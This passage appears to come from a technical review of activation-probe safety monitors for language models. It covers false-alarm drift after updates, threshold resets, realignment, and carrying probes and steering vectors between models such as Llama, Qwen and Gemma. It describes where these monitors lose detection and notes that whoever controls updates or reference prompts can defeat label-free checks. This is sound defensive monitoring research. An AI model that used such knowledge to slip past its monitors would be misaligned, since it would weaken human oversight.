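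When Mistral was trained from a base model into a chat model, the share of XSTest's safe prompts flagged by a probe in its middle layers rose from 5% to 48%. These prompts, such as a question about how to kill a process on a computer, deliberately resemble harmful ones. Shire and Kim suggest that safety training moves harmless prompts toward what the probe classifies as harmful, but they didn't test this explanation. If they are right, developers should expect more false alarms after updates meant to make a model safer, especially on innocent questions asked in alarming words.

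### Shift and spread of the harmless scores

The false-positive rate depends only on how harmless prompts score. Shire and Kim proposed that two numbers, the mean and the standard deviation of those scores, account for most of the change. Let μ₀ and σ₀ be the mean and standard deviation before the update, and μ₁ and σ₁ the values after it. Their two-moment model replaces each old score x with

modeled score = μ₁ + (x − μ₀) · σ₁/σ₀

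This shifts and stretches the old scores but keeps the shape of their distribution. The predicted new false-positive rate is the share of these modeled scores at or above the old threshold.

Suppose the old scores form a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so that the threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate is 2.33. Raising only the mean to 0.5 increases the rate to 3.4%, and raising only the standard deviation to 1.2 increases it to 2.6%. Together they increase it to 6.4%, because the threshold is then only (2.33 − 0.5)/1.2 = 1.52 standard deviations above the new mean. A developer who corrected only for the shift in the mean would still have more than twice the intended number of false alarms.

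The researchers registered their predictions for the second phase before they had any test scores from it, using dated entries in their own repository rather than a public registry. The model had to come within a factor of 1.5 of the measured change in at least 80% of 63 cases, which covered nine updates at several layers. It did so in 57 cases (90%), compared with 73% for a version with only the shift.

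In 41 of the 63 cases, the false-positive rate barely changed, so a model that predicts little change will be right. In the other 22, the two-moment model succeeded in 17 and the shift alone in 9. The second moment therefore matters most when the rate changes, which is when a developer needs it. The model can explain a change only after the fact, because it needs the new scores of the same prompts whose false-positive rate it describes.

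Shire and Kim did not register predictions for the counts of damaged cases. They chose the limits of 2 and 0.5 after seeing the first scores and sorted the 18 cases after seeing all the scores. Of the 107 registered predictions they list, 69 came true, 24 failed, and the rest were unsupported, refuted or never resolved. At least 16 of the 24 failed predictions overestimated the effect.

### Checks that need no new labels

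The same two numbers give a check that a developer can run after an update. It uses the harmless prompts that originally set the threshold T. The developer scores them on the new model, computes the mean and standard deviation, and compares the tails of two bell curves:

estimated ratio = [1 − Φ((T − μ₁)/σ₁)] / [1 − Φ((T − μ₀)/σ₀)]

The check raises a warning if the ratio is at least 2 or at most 0.5. In the example above, the ratio would be about 6.4.

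Shire and Kim tested the check on 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer from the first phase, of which about 103 were damaged on average. They measured the damage on harmless prompts that it hadn't used. For comparison, they applied a rule based on Duan's AUROC criteria and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard test of whether two sets of numbers come from the same distribution.

| Check | Damaged cases flagged | Undamaged cases cleared |
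|---|---|---|
| AUROC rule | 1.9% | 100% |
| Estimated ratio | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Counting alarms on the stored prompts | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | 96.6% | 54.3% |

The AUROC rule flagged two of the 156 cases. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test has the opposite problem, because it responds to any change in the scores, even changes too small to matter for the alarm rate. With 1,000 prompts in each set and the usual 5% significance level, a shift of about 0.15 standard deviations triggers it. For bell-shaped scores, this raises a 1% false-positive rate to only about 1.5%. Centered kernel alignment was no better as a guide. By this measure, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 were at least 99% similar at every layer, yet false alarms tripled.

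With 1,000 stored prompts, counting how many now trigger the alarm worked about as well as the formula, so a developer can skip the bell curves. With 200, a 1% alarm rate is only two prompts, and the formula's estimate, which uses all the scores, distinguished damaged from undamaged cases better than counting did.

These percentages are less certain than they would be with 156 independent cases, because the cases come from seven updates and neighboring layers of a model tend to behave alike. The estimate's performance also varied between updates. For Qwen2.5, it caught only about a third of the few damaged layers.

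### Resetting the threshold

If the false-positive rate has changed, the simplest repair is to choose a new threshold from the new model's scores on the stored harmless prompts. In the two-dimensional example with an upward shift of 1, the threshold moves from 3.67 to 4.67, and the rates return to 1% and 46%. This repair requires running the prompts through the new model once, so the developer must have kept the prompts themselves, not just their old scores.

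Shire and Kim compared this reset with other repairs that need no new labels. The table shows the false-positive rate after each repair as a multiple of its target, over the nine first-phase cases.

| Repair | False-positive rate ÷ target |
|---|---|
| New threshold from stored harmless prompts | 0.98–1.02 |
| New threshold from fresh harmless prompts | 0.96–1.02 |
| Old threshold's rank carried over in live traffic | 0.98–1.09 |
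| Inputs rescaled on the balanced training prompts | 1.01–1.71 |
| Inputs rescaled on live traffic | 4.7–24.4 |
| Realignment by ridge regression | off by more than a factor of 1.5 in 9 of 9 |
| Realignment by the Procrustes method | off by more than a factor of 1.5 in 6 of 9 |

The reset also worked in all nine cases when a small neural network replaced the linear probe. But the harmless prompts used for the reset have to resemble those the monitor will see. *The base case*, one of the anonymous submissions on post-training, found that a reset on harmless text from a different population left the false-positive rate off target.

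A developer without stored prompts could use live traffic to reset the threshold. If the old threshold was at the top 2% of last month's scores, the developer would set the new one at the top 2% of this month's. The result in the table is for traffic that is 1% harmful both before and after the update. When the harmful share rose to 5%, the additional harmful prompts scored high and raised the threshold, so detection fell to between 21% and 32%.

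Rescaling replaces the mean and standard deviation that the probe uses to standardize each coordinate of its input. The original values came from training prompts that were half harmful and half harmless. Live traffic is almost all harmless, so centering on it moves ordinary prompts to where the midpoint between the two classes was in training. In eight of the nine cases, rescaling was worse than leaving the probe unchanged.

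### Realignment at a fixed threshold

Realignment had looked like a nearly complete repair in Duan's experiments, which judged it by AUROC. Shire and Kim tested whether the old threshold also works again after realignment. They fitted the maps on the stored harmless prompts and kept the probe and threshold unchanged.

The AUROC was acceptable by Duan's standards in every case, with or without the repair. Across the first phase, the second phase and the fine-tuned Mistral models, ridge regression left the false-positive rate off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases, and the Procrustes method did so in 13. The researchers had predicted at least six failures out of nine in each group, so the Procrustes method did better than they expected in the second phase and on the fine-tuned Mistral models.

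The ridge results may occur because ridge regression pulls its predictions toward their average, which narrows the spread of the scores. If the standard deviation of bell-shaped scores shrinks by 15% and their order stays the same, a false-positive rate of 1% becomes 0.3%, while the AUROC doesn't change. The evidence for this explanation is mixed, since one of the researchers' predictions about it held and another failed.

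If an update leaves the ranking intact, as in all 18 of Shire and Kim's main cases, resetting the threshold is enough to restore the false-positive rate. If the update has ruined the ranking, no threshold can fix it, but a developer can realign first and then reset the threshold on the realigned scores.

### Whether the monitor still catches harmful cases

A reset uses only harmless prompts, so it can't show whether detection has changed. Suppose an update leaves the harmless scores in the two-dimensional example unchanged but moves the harmful mean from 2.24 to 1.5 standard deviations above the harmless mean. Detection would fall from 46% to 20%, but the false-positive rate would stay at exactly 1%, and no check based on harmless prompts would reveal the change.

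After the threshold was reset for the Mistral base-to-chat update, the monitor caught 35% of harmful prompts on one dataset, down from 40% before the update, and 63% on the other, down from 71%. In the remaining first-phase cases, detection was close to its earlier level or higher. Other updates could reduce detection more. Duan measured detection at a given false-positive rate on each updated model, in effect assuming a reset, so even a perfect reset would not recover these losses. At a 5% rate, detection fell by a median of 14 percentage points for the privacy monitor and 9 for the harmfulness monitor across all updates, including the mostly harmless quantizations.

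To find losses of detection, a developer needs to score labeled harmful prompts on each new version at the threshold in use. A party who controls the update or the reference prompts can defeat checks that use no labels, which is another reason to keep some labeled prompts secret. In Shire and Kim's tests, 47 to 99 labeled prompts for each category of harm were enough to reveal every large loss of detection, but gave only a rough estimate of its size. Shire and Kim designed this check after seeing the losses it was meant to find, so it still needs to be tested on new updates. It also covers only the categories for which the developer has collected prompts.

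## Carrying a direction from one model to another

A developer who replaces a model with a separately trained one can't keep the old direction as it is. The activations may differ in width, as with Qwen2.5-3B (2,048 dimensions) and Llama-3.1-8B (4,096). Even if the widths match, nothing in training makes a coordinate mean the same thing in both models. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B both have 32 layers and 4,096 dimensions, but *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* reports that ordinary probes from one performed at chance on the other in tests on trivia and harmful answers.

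A developer can carry a direction over to a new model in three ways. The first is to compute a new direction by running the same examples through the new model. The second is to fit a map between the two models' activation spaces and apply it to the old direction. The third is to describe every activation by its similarity to a shared set of reference examples, which gives both models the same coordinates.

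Recomputing the direction is the most direct method, and it worked for Llorente-Saguer in 12 small models and for Scherbakov and colleagues in three model families. But the developer needs the labeled examples, and a company that trained a monitor on private data may not be able to share them. The other two methods need no labeled examples for the new model.

Saying that a monitor "transfers" can mean that both models encode the concept, that a map fitted without labels carries the direction from one model to the other, or that the carried monitor still works at its old threshold. Each claim needs separate evidence, because a model can encode a concept that no carried probe detects, and a carried probe can rank cases well even when its old threshold no longer works.

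### The best detector and the best steering vector

What a developer should carry depends on whether the direction is for detection or steering. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared the two uses along a continuous family of directions:

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ, scaled to length one

Δμ is the difference in means, Σ is the covariance of activations within each class, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a number the researcher chooses. When λ is very large, Σ hardly matters and w is the difference in means. When λ is small, the formula gives less weight to directions in which examples of the same class vary a lot.

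In the earlier two-dimensional example with unequal noise, setting λ to 0 gives the logistic probe's direction, (1,2), and a very large λ gives the difference in means, (2,1). At λ = 2.5, the average of the two variances, the direction is close to (1,1) and the AUROC is 0.83, compared with 0.84 at λ = 0 and 0.80 at a very large λ.

Sadeghi and Becker tested this family in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, using true and false answers from TruthfulQA and positive and negative Yelp reviews. Stronger steering changes more of a model's behavior, so they compared steering vectors at strengths that changed the next-token predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount.

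Detection was best when λ was near the average variance, with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference in means. Steering worked best when the direction was closer to the difference in means. For truthfulness, the direction with λ at the average variance had 21% to 64% of the steering effect of the difference in means. The best λ for detection differed from the best λ for steering in all six combinations of model and concept, and in 59 of 60 combinations when the researchers also varied the layer.

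The best direction for steering is less certain. For sentiment, an intermediate direction steered 27% to 56% more strongly than the difference in means. When the researchers used the same texts for detection and steering, that advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank in Qwen.

The two-dimensional example suggests why the optima differ. The detector along (1,2) gives more weight to the second coordinate because it is less noisy, although harmful and harmless cases differ more in the first. Adding (1,2) to an activation therefore mostly changes the second coordinate, when it should mostly change the first.

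In Gemma, the most extreme case, the difference-in-means direction had an AUROC of only 0.60 for truthfulness and 0.63 for sentiment, yet steering with it clearly changed the model's behavior. A developer who chose a monitor by its steering effect could therefore end up with one that barely detects the concept.

### Different transfer rules for probes and steering vectors

To carry a direction from model A to model B, researchers run the same texts through both and fit a matrix M and an offset b:

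activation in B ≈ M · (activation in A) + b

A steering vector δ is a change in the activation, so the map's offset cancels. Adding δ in model A changes the mapped activation by Mδ, which is therefore the steering vector for model B.

A probe turns an activation into a score, so using A's probe on B means mapping B's activation back to A. This requires a second map, with matrix N and offset c, fitted in the reverse direction. If w is the probe's weight vector and h an activation in B, the score is

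w · (Nh + c) = (Nᵀw) · h + w · c

The carried probe is therefore Nᵀw, plus a constant.

Suppose B represents everything as A does, except that its second coordinate is four times as large. In the original two-dimensional example, with equal noise, (2,1) is both the probe and the steering vector in A. In B the steering vector becomes (2,4), while the probe becomes (2,0.25), because dividing its second weight by four keeps the scores the same. The carried probe keeps its AUROC of 0.94 and catches 46% of harmful cases at a 1% false-positive rate. If the developer used (2,4) as the probe by mistake, the AUROC would be 0.81 and the monitor would catch 14%.

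Using the wrong rule does as much harm in real models. A truthfulness probe carried from Llama to Gemma kept 89% of the above-chance AUROC of Gemma's own probe under the correct rule, but only 10% under the steering rule. Gemma's difference in means, carried to Llama under the correct rule, had 62% of the steering effect of Llama's own. Under the probe rule, it steered Llama slightly the wrong way.

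If the map only rotates and reflects, as in the Procrustes method, the two rules give the same vector. Such maps carried probes about as well as the ridge maps in 10 of 12 comparisons, but they were clearly worse at carrying sentiment probes into Gemma.

### How much survives the transfer

Sadeghi and Becker fitted their maps by ridge regression on 12,800 neutral Wikipedia texts, without concept labels. The table compares each carried direction with the new model's own direction. It gives the carried direction's score as a share of the new model's, using above-chance AUROC for probes and steering effect for differences in means.

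| From and to | Truthfulness, probe | Truthfulness, steering | Sentiment, probe | Sentiment, steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama to Qwen | 81% | 64% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama to Gemma | 89% | 44% | 86% | 72% |
| Qwen to Llama | 83% | 54% | 91% | 65% |
| Qwen to Gemma | 88% | 53% | 91% | 70% |
| Gemma to Llama | 91% | 62% | 91% | 70% |
| Gemma to Qwen | 89% | 69% | 91% | 81% |

Probes kept 81% to 91% and did better than steering vectors in 11 of the 12 comparisons. The researchers had decided in advance to call 80% or more strong sharing and less than 50% weak sharing. The truthfulness transfer from Llama to Gemma showed strong sharing for the probe and weak sharing for the steering vector, while the two sentiment transfers into Qwen showed strong sharing for both. In the other nine comparisons, the probe passed the 80% limit but the steering vector fell between the two limits, so they are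 inconclusive about whether models share steering vectors less than probes.

The shares also measure different things, because AUROC changes little near its maximum. When Sadeghi and Becker used the distance between the two classes' scores instead, the carried probes kept 65% to 79% of that distance and beat the steering vectors in 9 of 12 comparisons. All the comparisons come from only three models, so they are not independent.

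A probe carried over from another model can keep more than 80% of the above-chance AUROC of the new model's own probe and still detect far fewer cases. Suppose the new model's own probe has an AUROC of 0.96, which is 0.46 above chance. A carried probe that keeps 85% of that 0.46 has an AUROC of 0.89. If the scores are normally distributed, detection at a 1% false-positive rate falls from 56% with the model's own probe to 28% with the carried one.

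### Languages lost between two Gemma models

The two transfer rules come from earlier work on model stitching, in which researchers connect two models with a simple map. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitted such maps between smaller and larger models of the same family. They trained the maps in both directions together, with a penalty if mapping an activation to the other model and back changed it. (Chen, Merullo and colleagues are a different group from the Chen and colleagues who introduced persona vectors.)

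One way to test a map is to start a computation in one model and finish it in the other. Starting in Gemma 2 9B and finishing in the 2B model raised next-token prediction error 8% above the 2B model's own. Starting in the 2B model and finishing in the 9B model raised it 39% above the 9B model's own, so the smaller model's activations lacked much of what the larger one uses.

Probes trained on the full activations of a 70-million-parameter Pythia model transferred well to a 160-million-parameter one. Their average accuracy on eight datasets was about the same as that of probes trained on the larger model. Probes on a few sparse autoencoder features did worse without retraining, especially on datasets about code and language.

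Steering gave mixed results. For each of 20 European languages, Chen and colleagues computed a vector that should make Gemma answer in that language and carried it between the 2B and 9B models. The table shows how often the model answered in the intended language when given 163 prompts.

| Language | 2B, own vector | 2B, carried vector | 9B, own vector | 9B, carried vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
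| German | 81% | 79% | 85% | 83% |
| Spanish | 74% | 69% | 80% | 69% |
| French | 83% | 77% | 9% | 69% |
| Swedish | 69% | 48% | 79% | 31% |
| Greek | 85% | 48% | 87% | 4% |
| Czech | 42% | 2% | 55% | 0% |
| Latvian | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the 2B model, carried vectors worked at most 9% of the time for Bulgarian, Czech, Estonian, Finnish, Hungarian, Latvian, Lithuanian, Romanian, Slovak and Slovenian, although the model's own vectors worked 19% to 72% of the time. In the 9B model, transfer clearly failed for Bulgarian, Czech, Estonian, Finnish, Greek, Slovak and Slovenian. Transfer into the 9B model can't be judged for Hungarian, Latvian, Lithuanian, Polish and Romanian, because the model's own vectors failed for those languages too. For French, Italian, Dutch and Portuguese, the carried vector did much better than the 9B model's own, so the model's own vector isn't always a good benchmark.

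Transfer worked better for languages that are common in OpenWebText, the collection of web pages used to fit the maps, probably because it contains too little text in the rarer languages for the maps to preserve those languages' directions. This is a concern for monitoring, because ordinary web text also contains few examples of an AI agent deceiving its user or disabling its logs. Similarly, Sadeghi and Becker's maps explained 48% to 70% of the variation in activations on new neutral text but only 13% to 47% on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment. A developer can measure how well a map fits on unlabeled text that resembles what the monitor must detect.

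Chen and colleagues got weaker results when they carried vectors for following formatting instructions from one chat model to another. They suspect the maps failed on the chat template's markers, which don't occur in web text.

### Similarity to shared reference examples

*Relative Representations* avoids fitting a map. Both models process the same reference examples, called anchors, and each new activation x becomes a list of its angles to the anchors' activations:

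description of x = (angle to a₁, angle to a₂, …, angle to a_k)

With 300 anchors, every activation becomes a list of 300 numbers, whatever the model's width. A probe trained on one model's lists can therefore score lists from another model.

Suppose an activation is (3,2) and the anchors are (1,0) and (1,1). Its description is its angle to each anchor, (34°, 11°). If another model represents everything rotated by 90°, all the coordinates change but the description doesn't. If the other model instead stretches the second coordinate by a factor of four, the description becomes (69°, 7°), and the first model's probe may fail. So the method works only to the extent that the models arrange examples at similar angles.

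The main version joins the activations from all layers into one long vector before measuring angles, so the developer doesn't have to decide which layers correspond. The new model only has to process the anchors once, and the anchors don't need labels. If several older models have probes, the developer can pick the probe that works best on the other older models. The table gives AUROCs for probes chosen this way, averaged over target models.

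| Task | Probe trained on the target model | Carried probe |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, BeaverTails prompts | 0.949 | 0.864 |
| Harmful answers, Toxic-chat prompts | 0.875 | 0.836 |
| Whether a math solution will be correct | 0.818 | 0.780 |
| Correct option, MMLU exam questions | 0.962 | 0.962 |
| Correct option, TruthfulQA | 0.891 | 0.731 |

The drop on TruthfulQA comes mostly from Llama-3.2-3B, the model with the lowest accuracy on those questions. Its own probe worked well, but probes from every other model were near chance on it. Across the trivia tests, probes for the correct option carried over better to more accurate models. These probes may partly detect which option the model is about to choose, which for an accurate model is usually the correct one. Probes trained to predict the chosen option did transfer almost perfectly.

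Detection fell more than AUROC did after transfer. In a version of the BeaverTails test that asks the model a question about its own answer, AUROC for the correct judgment fell from 0.941 to 0.840, while detection at a 10% false-positive rate fell from 82% to about 60%. A monitor limited to a 1% false-positive rate would probably lose a larger share of its detections.

A difference in model size doesn't by itself prevent a probe from transferring. On MMLU, a probe carried from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to one with 70 billion had an AUROC of 0.948, compared with 0.960 for a probe trained on the larger model. Probes carried from the larger model to the smaller one were near chance, but even a probe trained on the smaller model reached only 0.682.

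### The same method after an update

*Relative Representations* also tested whether anchors protect a frozen probe when the model is updated. The probes were trained to separate unsafe XSTest prompts from safe ones that resemble them. The researchers then fine-tuned each of two Qwen2.5 models in four ways, using LoRA or QLoRA on 256 or 512 refusal examples. They kept the anchors' old activations, since an updated model's coordinates still correspond to those of the original. The table shows the range of average AUROC losses across each model's four updates.

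| Model | Ordinary probe | Anchors, one layer | Anchors, six layers joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.080–0.098 | 0.040–0.074 | 0.033–0.042 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.048–0.081 | 0.065–0.130 | 0.001–0.012 |

On the 7B model, the single-layer version lost more than the ordinary probe after every update, so anchors alone don't make a probe stable. The six-layer version did much better, but it used six layers, while each ordinary probe used one. Testing an ordinary probe on the same six layers would show how much of the benefit comes from the anchors. The six-layer probes also started with AUROCs of 0.993 to 0.995, where a small drop can reflect a much larger loss of separation. A fall from 0.995 to 0.983 means the distance between the two classes' scores has shrunk by about 18%.

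Running the anchors through the updated model reduced the losses of the 7B model's single-layer probes to between 0.033 and 0.067. It didn't reliably help the six-layer probes, and it made them worse after the 3B model's 512-example updates.

### From a shared concept to a working alarm

There is good evidence that separately trained models encode many of the same concepts, since researchers can use the same examples to compute a working direction for a concept in each model. The models also seem to arrange concepts similarly. Kozlowski and Boutyline found a good-to-bad dimension in Llama, and the same dimension appeared in Scherbakov and colleagues' Qwen directions.

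*Relative Representations* supports this with a test that uses no concept labels. The test hid which anchor was which and tried to match the anchors between two models using only the distances among them. It matched 20.7% correctly, compared with 0.16% by chance. Probes kept more than 90% of their AUROC even with these partly wrong matches, so they seem to rely more on the broad arrangement of topics than on exact positions. The broad arrangement may be enough to detect harmful requests, but the result is weaker evidence for concepts such as deception, because answers on the same topic can be honest or dishonest.

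A probe carried from one model to another may not detect a concept even when both models share it. Probes for correct math solutions had an AUROC of only about 0.53 when carried to GPT-OSS-20B, although a probe trained on that model reached 0.79. On the Toxic-chat prompts, carried probes reached 0.876 on OLMo-3-7B but 0.726 on Gemma-3-12B and 0.669 on GPT-OSS.

Sadeghi and Becker tested maps fitted on neutral text using directions for truthfulness, sentiment and whether a model can answer a question. Carried probes for the last of these kept 89% to 96% of their above-chance AUROC. The study included no direction for deception or harmful requests, so whether such maps work for those is still an open question.

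The evidence is weakest on whether the old model's threshold still works on the new model. Neither *Relative Representations* nor Sadeghi and Becker report false-positive rates at a threshold carried over from the old model. Chen and colleagues come closest, because their full-activation probes kept their accuracy, which depends on a cutoff. But they tested two small models from one family, and average accuracy doesn't show whether a strict limit on false alarms still holds.

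There are mathematical reasons to expect the old threshold to work poorly on carried scores. Leaving out the constant w · c doesn't affect the AUROC, but it shifts every carried score relative to the threshold. Ridge maps may also narrow the spread of the scores, as they may have done in Shire and Kim's realignment tests. Suppose harmful cases score 3 standard deviations above harmless ones, and a map moves every score 30% closer to the harmless mean. The AUROC stays at 0.98, but at the old threshold the false-positive rate falls from 1% to 0.04% and detection falls from 75% to 37%.

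Resetting the threshold on harmless prompts would correct both errors. The developer would still need labeled harmful examples to measure detection, and could use them to train a new probe instead. Carrying a monitor from one model to another is therefore most useful when the developer has no such examples, but its failures are also hardest to notice then because detection can't be measured.
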